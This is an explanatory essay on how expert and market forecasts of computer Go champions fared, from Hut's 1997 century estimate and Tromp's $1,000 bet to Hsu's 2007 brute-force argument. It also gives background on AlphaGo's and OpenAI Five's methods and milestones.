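# Expert forecasts of superhuman play in Go and Dota 2, and how they turned out

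## Background: the two games, the methods and the dates to be forecast

Go is a board game that people have played in East Asia for more than 2,500 years. Dota 2 is a team video game that the American company Valve released in 2013. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, won four out of five games of Go against the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. OpenAI Five, a program from the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, beat the Dota 2 world champions at a cut-down version of the game in April 2019.

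Few people working on these problems expected either result so soon. Before 2016, many Go programmers and AI researchers thought a win over top professionals was about ten years away. Reinforcement learning specialists, including OpenAI's own, mostly thought that a game as long as Dota 2 would need new kinds of algorithm. How badly these forecasts missed depends a good deal on exactly what each forecaster predicted. Judging that requires some knowledge of the games, how people measure strength in them, and the methods behind the programs.

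### Go and its ranks

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19×19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that described AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game for Go, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. A game with b legal moves per turn and d turns can be played in roughly b^d ways, which is about 10^360 for Go and 10^123 for chess.

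Those numbers explain less than they seem to, since nobody can search 10^123 chess games either. Chess programs also had a quick way to judge an unfinished game, which Go programs lacked. In chess, adding up the pieces each side has left gives a usable first estimate. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether their group will survive and how much of the board it will influence, which may only become clear many moves later.

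Go players measure strength in grades. Beginners start around 30-kyu and count down to 1-kyu as they improve, then move to amateur 1-dan and up to about 7-dan. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1-dan to 9-dan, with much smaller steps. When two players of unequal strength meet, the weaker one may put extra stones, called handicap stones, on the board before play starts. One amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone, so a 3-dan who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half the time.

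A Go program far too weak to play a strong human on equal terms can still be ranked by the handicap it needs. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, counts one amateur grade as one stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone. It places a professional 1-dan at 6⅓ dan on the amateur scale and a professional 9-dan at 9 dan. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese inseis (apprentice professionals, whom the site counts as amateur 6-dan) each gave eleven stones to Handtalk, then the world's leading program. One of them won and two lost. Eleven grades below 6-dan is 6-kyu, so on this evidence Handtalk played at about 6-kyu, the level of a middling club player.

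The figure is uncertain because someone who plays the same program repeatedly learns its weaknesses. According to computer-go.info, Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5-kyu who had learned Handtalk's weaknesses over many games, gave it twenty handicap stones in 1998 and still won. By the same conversion, that game puts the program near 25-kyu, not far above a novice. Gailly's commercial copy may have been weaker than the tournament version, but it is hard to believe it was nineteen grades weaker. The problem eased from 2008, when all the leading programs had a random element in their play, which made it harder to set the same trap twice.

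From about that time, the usual public measure of a Go program's strength was its rank on KGS, an online server where programs played ordinary games against people and were ranked in the same way. Researchers also use Elo ratings, which come from chess and in which the expected result depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated D points higher is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the games. At D = 230 this is 79 percent, and Silver and colleagues treated that gap as roughly one amateur dan on KGS.

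### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and spends in-game gold on items that make the hero stronger. A team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. All ten players act at once, in real time, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program made roughly 20,000 decisions per game, because it acted on every fourth frame and the game runs at 30 frames a second. Each time, it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

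These figures make Dota look harder than it is when compared with Go's 150 moves per game and 250 options per move. OpenAI acknowledged this in June 2018, when it announced OpenAI Five. It said that most actions in Dota, such as ordering a hero to walk somewhere, matter little on their own, while almost every move in Go is strategic. In the same announcement, OpenAI put the number of valid actions at about 1,000 per step, excluding the continuous parts, so the count depends heavily on how one divides up a continuous map. Dota still differs from Go in its hidden information and in the long delay between a decision and its result.

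### The methods

Chess programs beat people with alpha-beta search. The program looks ahead move by move to some depth, scores the positions it reaches with a formula, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best option. Once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it saves time by skipping the other replies, since they cannot change its choice. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. But the method depends on a good scoring formula, and nobody had one for Go. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs could use the extra speed to look deeper. The growth of computing power was therefore a poor basis for forecasting progress in Go during those years.

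Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, replaces the formula with simulated games. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. At every branching point, it follows the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus that shrinks as the program tries that move more often. Promising moves therefore get most of the simulations, but the program still tries the others occasionally. With more simulations, the estimates improve and in the limit converge on perfect play, so faster machines again meant stronger programs.

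Even specialists described the strength of these programs inconsistently. Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues wrote in *The grand challenge of computer Go* (2012) that the programs played at "human-master levels" and were beginning to challenge top professionals. That was generous, at least for the full-size board, where the program Zen beat 9-dan professionals that year with four or five handicap stones. David Silver, a co-author of the 2012 paper, wrote with his DeepMind colleagues in 2016 that the same family of programs had reached strong amateur play.

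A neural network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts, example by example, until its outputs fit the data. AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, which lets the search concentrate on a few plausible moves. A value network takes a position and gives a single number that estimates who will win. Go programmers had lacked a way to make this estimate with little computation.

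In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions rather than by copying correct answers. It shifts towards the actions that tended to bring more reward. In Go, the reward can be simply +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In self-play, the program plays against current or older copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. AlphaGo's networks learned first from human games and then from self-play, whereas OpenAI Five learned by self-play from a random start.

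Long games strain this kind of learning. A decision in the fifth minute may pay off in the thirtieth, and the program has to find out which of the thousands of actions in between deserve the credit. Programmers usually discount the future to keep the problem manageable. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The planning horizon, as a half-life, is the time after which a reward's weight has halved, or ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps. With γ = 0.9997 and 7.5 steps a second, that is about five minutes. (Berner and colleagues preferred another measure, the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, which turns the same setting into a horizon of a little over seven minutes. The two are easy to mix up.)

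Researchers expected to handle long games with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the program learns high-level plans and another learns the low-level actions that carry them out. OpenAI Five had no such division. Its developers trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that changes the program's behaviour in small steps.

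### What counts as beating people

"A computer beats humans at Go" can refer to several milestones, which were reached at different times. Beating a strong amateur has no clear date. The program Zen won a single even game against a Japanese player of about 6-dan in March 2014. Later that year Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6-dan, beat the rival program Crazy Stone by three games to one, and in 2015 he beat Zen by the same score. A single win can be an upset, so a match is better evidence of who is stronger. In 2015 a good amateur could still win a match against the best publicly known programs.

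A program first beat a professional Go player without a handicap between 5 and 9 October 2015, when AlphaGo won five games to none against Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2-dan. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016. For those three and a half months, outsiders who gave odds on a program's first win over a professional were forecasting something that had already happened.

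Fan Hui, a 2-dan, was still some way below the top players. Seven professional grades separate a 2-dan from a 9-dan, which is a little over two stones on computer-go.info's conversion. The gap to the very best players is larger, because the scale stops at nine and some 9-dans are stronger than others. This affects how to read the ten-year forecast, which DeepMind's researchers attached to two different events in the same week. In their scientific paper, they wrote that beating a professional without handicap had been thought to be at least a decade away. In *AlphaGo*, a blog post for general readers, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that experts had expected it to take another ten years for a computer to beat one of the world's "elite group" of professionals. If "elite" means only the few strongest players, Fan Hui was not among them, and the forecast was still unresolved when they wrote.

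Lee Sedol did qualify, and AlphaGo beat him in four of five games in March 2016, losing only the fourth. It could therefore beat a player of his strength, but not every time. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in all three games.

How hard Dota 2 is for a bot depends as much on the rules as on the opponent. OpenAI began with a one-against-one version, which it described as much simpler than the full five-against-five game, and its bot beat professionals in August 2017 at The International, the game's annual championship. The one-against-one version involves no teamwork, and fast reactions matter more in it. The bot reacted in 67 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person. Much of the work needed to build a five-player team therefore still remained after this result.

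Five-against-five play came next, under restrictions that OpenAI changed over time. In June 2018 both sides had to use the same heroes, nobody could turn invisible, and each team had several couriers (units that fetch items) instead of the usual one. By April 2019 most of these restrictions were gone, but the program could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed the items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five never played the full game, so its win over the champions did not settle forecasts that named a date for the full game.

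There is more evidence about reliability for Dota 2 than for Go. OpenAI let the public play the program over the internet for four days after the championship match. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but the rate is still about 99 percent without them. The champions' defeat was therefore not a fluke, though the losses suggest that a few teams had found a repeatable way to beat the program.

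The dates below are those relevant to the forecasts. They come mainly from computer-go.info for Go and from Berner and colleagues for OpenAI Five. Scores list the program's wins first.

| Date | Match | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 (public from 27 January 2016) | AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, professional 2-dan | 5–0 | No handicap |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol, professional 9-dan | 4–1 | No handicap |
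| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo v. Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 | No handicap |
| August 2017 | OpenAI's bot v. professionals at The International | Bot won | One against one |
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI Five v. staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility |
| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five v. a team of commentators | 2–1 | Several couriers; the audience picked the heroes in the lost game |
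| 22–23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five v. paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans, at The International | 0–2 | Hero line-ups fixed in advance |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five v. OG, world champions | 2–0 | 17 heroes, no items for controlling several units |

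## The Go forecasts of 1997: a hundred years, 60 percent by 2020, and a $1,000 bet

After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, Go was the obvious next challenge for computers. Several people made forecasts that year, and the dates they gave or implied differ by most of a century. They disagreed partly because some were predicting when a program would beat a strong amateur and others when one would beat a champion.

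### A hundred years

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go fan, gave the longest estimate. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," he said in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), "maybe even longer." His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could take up Go and beat every existing program within a few months.

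That was a fair description of the programs. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes a game that a program lost despite a huge handicap in its favor. It kept fighting a stronger opponent on even terms when slow, safe moves would have protected its lead. A few weeks earlier, the professional Janice Kim had given Handtalk a similar handicap and won. But the programs' weakness in 1997 was little evidence of how fast they would improve. Hut worked outside AI, and the article doesn't quote him estimating the rate of progress.

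David Fotland, a computer engineer at Hewlett-Packard, made the technical case. He had written The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs. He gave no date, but told the newspaper that "brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go," and he thought a program would have to "play smart like a person". He had built his own that way. It recognised some 1,100 patterns, each linked to a sequence of suggested moves, and had about 200 broader ideas, such as attacking a weak group. In a typical turn it considered only five or ten of the roughly 200 available moves.

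The New York Times supported this with arithmetic. A search 14 moves ahead in Go covers about ten thousand trillion (10^16) possibilities, even after skipping the lines of play that cannot matter. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a Go computer would need a year and a half to choose one move. The same search in chess covers 50 or 60 billion possibilities and would take about five minutes.

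Those figures make the Go search nearly 200,000 times larger, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. If computers kept doubling in speed every two years, they would make up the difference around 2032, after about 35 years rather than a hundred.

The rest of the pessimism came from the lack of any good way to score a Go position. Strong players judged positions by recognising patterns, and programmers found that ability very hard to put into code. If copying it was the only way forward, a forecast about Go was also a forecast about human-like AI, which makes an estimate of a century seem less strange. The reporter himself linked the two, writing that a win over a champion would be a sign of AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

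Some other approaches were on show that same week at an AI conference in Providence, Rhode Island. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) described an exhibition there of programs for seven games. It also covered TD-Gammon, an IBM backgammon program whose neural network had learned by playing against itself. The bridge program GIB dealt out many possible versions of the hidden cards and picked the play that worked best on average. "In a way, the simulations stand in for judgment," said its author, Matthew Ginsberg. AlphaGo later relied on closely related forms of self-play and simulation.

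In 1997, neural networks did not look like a promising approach to Go. Peterson also reported that they had generally done less well in games without an element of chance, including Go, and that the Go program in the exhibition was the farthest from championship level.

Fotland's remark proved more accurate than Hut's, since AlphaGo did not win by the exhaustive search Fotland was dismissing. But he was wrong to think that the alternative was to make a program play like a person. Hut's estimate was far too long, since Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo less than 19 years after the article appeared. When the reporter asked for his reaction, in a piece that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Hut replied, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." The reporter also withdrew his own remark about what a win would mean for AI.

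### Sixty percent by 2020

People who traded on the question in 1997 were much less pessimistic. In August a program beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, in six straight games, and someone on an internet mailing list asked how long it would take computers to beat the best human players at Go. Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, replied that traders on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave odds of about 60 percent that a computer would become Go champion before 2020.

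Players on such a market use play money to trade contracts that pay one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 0.60, someone who thinks the event is 75 percent likely expects to gain 0.15 by buying, and someone who thinks it is 40 percent likely expects to gain 0.20 by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. Once nobody wants to move the price further, people read it as the group's probability.

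A single price of this kind is weak evidence. Finney did not report how many people had traded, and a handful of enthusiasts can set the price of an obscure claim. Traders risked no real money. Anyone who was sure the price was wrong might also have to wait 22 years for the payout, and could instead bet the same play money on claims that would settle sooner.

The price also does not determine the expected date. Finney took it to mean that a computer champion was unlikely to come soon, because the players had considerable doubt about even the far more powerful machines of 2020. That is a reasonable reading, but the price fits many others. If the chance of success was the same every year, the probability would reach 50 percent in the middle of 2014, which is ln 2 / ln 2.5, or about 76 percent, of the way through the period. If success was impossible for the first ten years and had the same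 chance each year after that, the date moves to about the end of 2016. A group that was 60 percent sure of a win in 2019, and sure there would be none before, would have produced the same price.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, so on any ordinary reading of the claim, the event happened by 2020. The Brier score is a forecast's squared error, so lower is better. The 60 percent forecast scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.25. Someone who believed Hut's hundred-year estimate and said 10 percent would have scored 0.81. The 60 percent forecast shows that the hundred-year view was not universal in 1997, but one event cannot show that the traders were skilled forecasters.

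### Cook's survey and Tromp's bet

Darren Cook, a British software developer living in Japan, had been researching computer Go since 1993. He was writing a program that he wanted to play "at shodan level and above" (shodan is Japanese for 1-dan). In 1997 he asked Go programmers and others when a 1-dan program would first appear. According to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), he also asked when programs would beat world champions.

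The published accounts of the bet that followed give none of the individual answers, but they do record the reaction of John Tromp, a Dutch researcher and 1-kyu player. Computer-go.info quotes him wondering whether people would still make "such optimistic estimates" with, say, $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

The offer only makes sense if many of the answers fell well before 2011. In his remark, Tromp does not say how far before, or how widely the answers were spread. The survey's average error is therefore unknown, even though it is the nearest thing to an expert forecast from 1997.

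The optimism likely came partly from the estimate of how strong programs already were. According to computer-go.info, the strongest programs of 1997 were around 1-kyu, one grade below 1-dan, but handicap games at the end of that year put Handtalk nearer 6-kyu, six grades below 1-dan.

In 1997 the program Handtalk beat a Japanese girl ranked 2-kyu by 6.5 points, which made it look stronger than it was. Its author, Chen Zhixing, recalled the game in computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* and admitted that the girl was bad at reading whether groups would live or die. Japanese grades were also easier to earn than European ones. Anyone who judged programs by results like this would have thought 1-dan was close.

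Others had been willing to risk money on an opposing prediction. The foundation of the Taiwanese businessman Ing Chang-ki offered over a million US dollars for a program that could win without a handicap. The New York Times described the required opponent as a human champion, but computer-go.info describes the opponents as apprentice professionals, who would be much easier to beat. Even so, when the sponsorship ended after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

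Tromp's bet had a precedent in chess. David Levy recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that in 1968, when he was Scottish chess champion, he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won that bet, then a second one for another five years.

### The two matches

Cook waited until the last four days of December 2010 to play the match, at the London Open Go Tournament. By then Tromp had risen to European 2-dan. Beating him was therefore a harder test than the survey's, because a program could reach 1-dan and still lose.

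The players cut the match from ten games to a maximum of seven. Each side had 90 minutes, followed by overtime at 20 moves per five minutes. Under the original terms, Cook could run any program on any hardware he could bring to the playing site. Cook took this to mean equipment a serious hobbyist might have at home, and Tromp thought a $5,000 limit was reasonable. They later agreed that the computer had to be in the room for the first two games, after which Cook could connect to a remote machine.

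Cook used Fotland's program, Many Faces of Go, which had changed a good deal since 1997 and, like the other strong programs, now used Monte Carlo tree search. Tromp won 4–0. According to the British Go Association's *London Open 2010*, Cook ran the program on his laptop. A contributor to the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010) thought the hardware in the first two games was little better than an ordinary computer, and believed that the copy of Many Faces ranked 2-dan on KGS had about six times as much computing power.

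Zen, the strongest candidate, did not take part because its author had declined to enter it. It had a higher rank on KGS than Many Faces, and computer-go.info inferred from that rank that it should be able to beat Tromp. Tromp felt that the score of his win hid how close the games had been. The British Go Association reported that he would not repeat the bet, because he expected to lose within a couple of years if programs kept improving at the same rate.

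Tromp lost thirteen months later. The American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced a best-of-five match on KGS in January 2012, this time with no money at stake, with Tromp playing from New York and Zen from Japan. Zen ran on a machine with two six-core processors. The forum thread *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (hyperpape, 2012) reported that Zen's author expected this version to be half a stone to one stone weaker than the usual one.

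Tromp won the first game after Zen squandered a big lead, then lost the next three. In the third he resigned after only 65 moves, as badukJr noted in the same thread. gogameguru suggested that Tromp might have been tired, since the games started at eight in the evening and the last was on a Monday. Another player, Uberdude, thought Tromp needed no excuse because Zen was strong.

Forum readers' expectations had changed a lot in a single year. Before the 2010 match, 22 of the 36 people who voted in *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010) backed Tromp and seven backed the computer. In the poll for the rematch, 24 of 39 chose Zen, and the most popular predicted score, 3–1, was correct, though some of them may have voted after play had begun.

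### Too early for amateurs, too late for professionals

The date of the first 1-dan program depends on which grades one accepts. Zen reached at least 1-dan on KGS in 2009, but many players distrusted programs' online ranks. John Fairbairn argued in the 2010 forum discussion that people did not take these games seriously and had not studied the programs' weaknesses. A Polldaddy commenter, apparently Fotland, doubted that any Monte Carlo program could yet play at European 1-dan level, whatever computer it ran on, but expected one to do so within a few years. The rematch with Tromp settled the question, so a program first reached 1-dan sometime between 2009 and January 2012.

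Cook's respondents therefore expected a 1-dan program too soon, if Tromp described their answers fairly. Hut expected the defeat of the best players about eighty years too late. These forecasts mostly answered different questions, so without the survey's answers on world champions, nobody can say whether the programmers of 1997 predicted that defeat any better than Hut, a layman.

The errors also fit the uneven pace of progress. In the fourteen years between the end of 1997 and January 2012, the best program rose seven or eight grades, from about 6-kyu to European 2-dan or 3-dan. A top professional was six or seven grades higher on computer-go.info's scale, and AlphaGo reached that level about four years later.

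Few of those who watched Tromp lose expected this. Two months later Zen still needed handicap stones against a professional, as the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) reported. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* suggested that the same version of Zen might become world champion with a few orders of magnitude more computing time. Forum members had evidence against that. In 2009 the program MoGo, running on 640 processor cores of a supercomputer, had won only one game in four against the 9-dan professional Zhou Junxun, even with seven handicap stones.

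Running the existing programs on more hardware did not seem enough, and people in the thread gave distant dates. Suji thought top professionals would still crush any program on any hardware, but wrote that in twenty years, "who knows who'll win". Mike Novack broadly agreed, but put more weight on the chance of another breakthrough than on faster machines. Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo a little over four years later.

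## Feng-hsiung Hsu's 2007 forecast: the right date by the wrong method

Feng-hsiung Hsu, a key designer of Deep Blue who had moved to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, made a much bolder forecast more than four years before Tromp lost to Zen. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that a Go machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years, using the kind of search that had worked for chess. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie before that deadline of October 2017, so Hsu was right about the date. But AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search, and he had expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant role.

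Hsu had a stake in the question, since he was organising a student project to test his ideas and hoped a full-scale one would follow. He claimed that the machine could be built, which is a little weaker than claiming that it would be, and he wrote only that he wouldn't bet against it appearing in time. He also knew how such forecasts can go wrong. His article begins with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would surpass people at chess within ten years, but they took forty.

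### The calculation

Hsu's confidence came from chess. Early chess programmers wanted their programs to consider only the moves a person would find meaningful, and for decades those programs never got past the level of a typical tournament player. In the late 1970s a program called Chess 4.x did better by examining every legal move to a fixed depth. Its programmers thought it played at about the typical level, but on a supercomputer it won a tournament among players rated some 400 points higher. Later measurements showed that each extra ply (one move by one player) added 200 to 300 rating points. Hsu had set out to exploit this. He recalled in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that one of his original goals was to see what happened when a chess machine ran a thousand times faster.

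By 2007 he thought Go programmers were repeating the old mistake. The leading ones all belittled brute force, as Fotland had ten years earlier.

Deep Blue searched 12 plies ahead in every line of play. Hsu's figures imply 38 legal moves per turn in chess, and he put Go at 200 or more. He called this nearly ten times as many, though 200 is only about five times 38. With b legal moves per turn, a full 12-ply search covers b^12 positions, but a program can skip most of them. Alpha-beta search cuts the effective number of moves per turn from b to about its square root. Hsu wanted to add recursive null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had not used. He thought it would bring the number down to about the fourth root of b. In null-move pruning, the program runs a shallower search in which one side skips its turn. If that side still stands well, the program stops examining the line, because a real move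 would presumably be at least as good as skipping.

For 12 plies, those rules give the following numbers of positions:

| | Chess, 38 moves per turn | Go, 200 moves per turn |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning (b^12) | 9 × 10^18 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Alpha-beta (b^6) | 3 billion | 64 trillion |
| Alpha-beta and null-move pruning (b^3) | 55,000 | 8 million |

With both kinds of pruning, a Go search examines fewer positions than the 3 billion in a chess search that uses alpha-beta alone. Hsu concluded that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could look 12 plies ahead in Go.

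The machine would still have to evaluate the positions it reached, and this would take most of the computation. Hsu estimated that determining whether one group of stones would live or die might take a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A typical game can have more than ten such groups at once, and the fate of one may affect the next. In the worst case, the numbers of positions multiply, so ten groups that each need a search of 1,000,000 positions would together need a search of 10^60.

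Hsu's solution was to store the result of each local fight and reuse it until something nearby changed. In chess, the bookkeeping had taken as much time as the method saved. He expected it to work better in Go, where a fight usually occupies a small part of a large board. He thought it "conceivable" that judging a position would then require searching no more than 1,000 to 1,000,000 extra positions in total.

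To get the computing power for this, he multiplied three factors of 100. A single chip made with the newest technology could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Running 480 such chips together would add at least another factor of 100. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would supply the third over ten years, assuming a doubling about every 18 months. Together these give a millionfold increase, enough to build a tree as big as Deep Blue's even if every position in it needed the most computation he had estimated. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough.

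Hsu's last assumption was that the best Go players look about as far ahead as the best chess players. If so, he reasoned, this machine would play Go as well as Deep Blue had played chess.

A year earlier, Bob Myers, who ran a website about computer Go, had used similar arithmetic to reach a very different date. He told the Taipei Times (2006) that chess methods might master Go sometime in the 22nd century. He assumed that judging a position took 100 times as long as in chess and that each turn offered four times as many moves, and he arrived at a factor of 10^27 (the newspaper lost the exponent and printed 1,027), or about 90 doublings. Those inputs give a factor that large only if the program searches about 41 plies ahead with no pruning. With 12 plies and alpha-beta search, they give a factor of about 400,000, which takes 28 years to reach. The choice of depth and pruning therefore moves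 the date by a century. Hsu had not yet tested his choices in a working Go program.

### What Go programmers had already tried

Go programmers had tested one of these techniques, null-move pruning. They discussed it in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (2007), a thread on the computer-go mailing list that began when Joshua Shriver posted a link to Hsu's article. Erik van der Werf had tried it in his program Magog, where it made the search much smaller but the program consistently weaker. Magnus Persson's program Viking searched deeper with it but played no better, though he said he might have implemented it badly.

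Hsu had expected null-move pruning to be safer in Go than in chess. A chess player must move, and in some positions every move makes things worse, so a program that tests such a position by skipping a turn can misjudge it. In Go a player may always pass. The programmers accepted this but objected for other reasons. Null-move pruning saves time by searching less deeply after the pass, and Don Dailey pointed out that threats in Go are often too distant and indirect for a shallow search to find. Steve Uurtamo added that a free turn is worth a lot, as much as a handicap stone early in the game. A side that gives one away rarely still has a good position, so the program can seldom prune anything.

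Hsu's date depended on null-move pruning. Without it, the Go search is about 21,000 times larger than the chess one. Even his million-fold machine would then be 20 to 20,000 times too slow, depending on how much computation it takes to judge each position. At one doubling every 18 months, that adds about 7 to 22 years. With this one correction, Hsu's own figures point to a champion between 2024 and 2039.

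Hsu's treatment of life and death looked doubtful too. The Numenware blog post *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* objected that deciding which stones are alive can be as hard as the original problem, and that a program would need a lot of time to check which stored results still held. On the mailing list, Eric Boesch gave the example of a single black stone in the centre of an empty board. Any Go player knows it can live, but he bet that nobody would prove it within five years, even with a computer. A Go program has to guess well where proof would take too much computation. Tests of programs from 2012 and 2013 in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search* support this. A few of the best programs could solve most of the test positions within their simulated games, but finding the answer by searching the whole board remained difficult.

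In a fairly direct trial of chess methods, the leading chess programmer Chrilly Donninger had written a chess-style Go program called Suzie with the Go programmer Peter Woitke. Boesch estimated that it was about 600 Elo points behind the best programs on the small 9×9 board, which means it should win about 3 percent of its games against them. As far as is known, nobody built Hsu's million-fold machine, so his method never had a full test, but the parts that programmers tried had gone badly.

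### The method he passed over

Hsu acknowledged that Monte Carlo programs had done well on the 9×9 board, but he had a "hunch" that they would not matter much in beating the best players on the full board. Chess probably influenced him, because he had seen programs that examined every move overtake selective ones, and Monte Carlo tree search is also selective. The basic idea was also not new. Brügmann (1993), in *Monte Carlo Go*, had already used a random optimisation method from physics to play the game.

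But playing simulated games to the end avoids the need for evaluation, the problem for which Hsu proposed to use most of his extra computing power. Seven years after Hsu's article, *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, published in the same magazine, called skipping the evaluation entirely the best solution.

The change of 2006 also let Go programs play better on faster machines. Fotland wrote on the mailing list that version 11 of Many Faces of Go, an older program, looked one ply ahead on the whole board, with some follow-up of unsettled positions, and examined about 200 positions in each local fight. He had fixed those limits to suit the hardware of 2000, so a faster processor let the program move sooner but didn't change its moves. Monte Carlo programs could use the extra time to simulate more games, and Dailey reported a nearly constant gain in Elo rating for each doubling of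 speed.

By October 2007 Monte Carlo programs were starting to do well against people too. MoGo's two accounts on the KGS server were ranked 2-kyu and 3-kyu, and Crazy Stone was ranked 2-kyu. Fotland had argued that these programs beat other programs by playing strange moves, which people would handle better. When he heard their ranks, he put his own program, Many Faces, at 4-kyu to 6-kyu and conceded that they were stronger. Within about a year he had combined Many Faces with Monte Carlo search and won the computer Go world championship.

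In the thread, Terry McIntyre wondered whether Microsoft's research on predicting professionals' moves could help a Monte Carlo program narrow its search. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, replied that his program already did something similar. The exchange looks more important now than it did then, because AlphaGo later used a neural network's move predictions to narrow its search.

In August 2008 MoGo, running the method on 800 processor cores of a supercomputer in Amsterdam, beat Kim Myungwan, a professional 8-dan, on the full board with nine handicap stones. By computer-go.info's conversion, a player who needs nine stones against an 8-dan professional is about 1-kyu. That is between four and five grades better than Handtalk in 1997, though the estimate rests on one game. MoGo still had to improve by nine stones to play Kim without a handicap, and it was already using a machine that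 few programmers could hope to use.

Hsu had suggested FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure, as a cheap way to build his machine. Koizumi, Ishii and colleagues (2009) later used FPGAs for Go in *Acceleration of Monte-Carlo Go by FPGA-based Hardware*, but to speed up simulated games rather than Hsu's kind of search.

### How much credit the date deserves

Dailey made almost the opposite mistake from Hsu. He had a strong hunch that MoGo's approach was the best way forward, but he thought a computer would need a few decades to beat the best players, probably with some new technique. Uurtamo shared Hsu's doubts about Monte Carlo methods. He pointed out that the steady gains Dailey relied on came from weak programs, and that almost any curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. He estimated that programs still had to improve by about 15 stones. Dailey answered that people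 had predicted for decades that chess programs would level off in the same way, and they never had. He believed that special hardware could already bring a Go program to low dan or better, but he would not predict that one would reach the top human level any time soon.

Judged by date alone, Hsu's forecast was better than Dailey's. Scoring forecasts this way has some merit, because it stops people from explaining away their failures. But readers in 2007 did not know the outcome and could only judge Hsu's reasons, and on his calculation alone he was lucky to get the date right. He expected chess-style search to produce a champion within ten years. Programmers already had good evidence that a crucial part of that search did not work, and the success came from a family of methods he had set aside.

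A much more casual guess was equally accurate. Hans Berliner, a well-known chess programmer, looked at a Go board during a Deep Blue match in 1997, shook his head and said "maybe in 20 years". Phil Straus, an amateur 2-dan who was there, recalled the remark in the American Go E-Journal's *Your Move/Readers Write* (2014). He thought Berliner had been too pessimistic, because a program had by then beaten Straus himself. If Berliner meant the best players, twenty years was almost exactly right. That makes it hard to give Hsu's six-page argument much credit for the accuracy of his date.

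Hsu deserves more credit for his general premise that a program could play Go at the highest level without imitating human thought, provided that its search improved with faster hardware. Monte Carlo tree search met that condition and had already overtaken the programs built on human Go knowledge. Members of the mailing list were right about null-move pruning, but its failure was weak evidence about whether another search would succeed. Dailey had found the better method but still expected decades of work. Hsu's experience with chess gave him a better sense of how much a program can improve once more computing power makes it stronger.

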